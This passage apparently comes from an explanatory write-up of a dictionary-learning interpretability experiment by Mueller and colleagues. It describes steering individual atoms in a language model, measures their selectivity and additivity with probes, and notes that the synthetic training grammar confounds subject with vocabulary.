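By the usual measures, the atoms separated the properties well. Most atoms responded to only one property, though each property was spread over at least ten atoms. For each property value, such as "science", the researchers chose the atom with the largest estimated effect on it and steered that atom to five times its highest normal strength. They used probes on the model's last layer to measure what changed.

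Steering selectivity is the size of the intended change divided by the sum of the changes to unrelated properties. If steering the "science" atom changes the measure for science by 3, and changes eight unrelated measures by 1.25 each, the selectivity is 3/10, or 0.3. The average for ordinary ReLU and TopK dictionaries was between 0.25 and 0.32. Steering increased the intended property, but the side effects usually added up to about three to four times the intended change. A few atoms had much higher selectivity, above 1.

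Average selectivity for these dictionaries was about as low when the correlation between the properties in the training sentences was 0.1 as when it was 0.9. The side effects therefore did not come mainly from properties that occurred together.

Mueller and colleagues also steered two atoms at once. The combined effect was close to the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.93, where 1 is a perfect prediction. The atoms therefore barely interfered with each other, even though each one changed several properties. Someone who knew all the effects of each atom could predict what a combination would do, but couldn't assume that steering a "science" atom would leave sentiment unchanged.

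The experiment can't show whether the "fantasy" atom tracked a subject or a list of words. The grammar that produced the sentences gave each domain its own stock phrases, such as "the evil sorcerer", so the subject and its vocabulary always appeared together.
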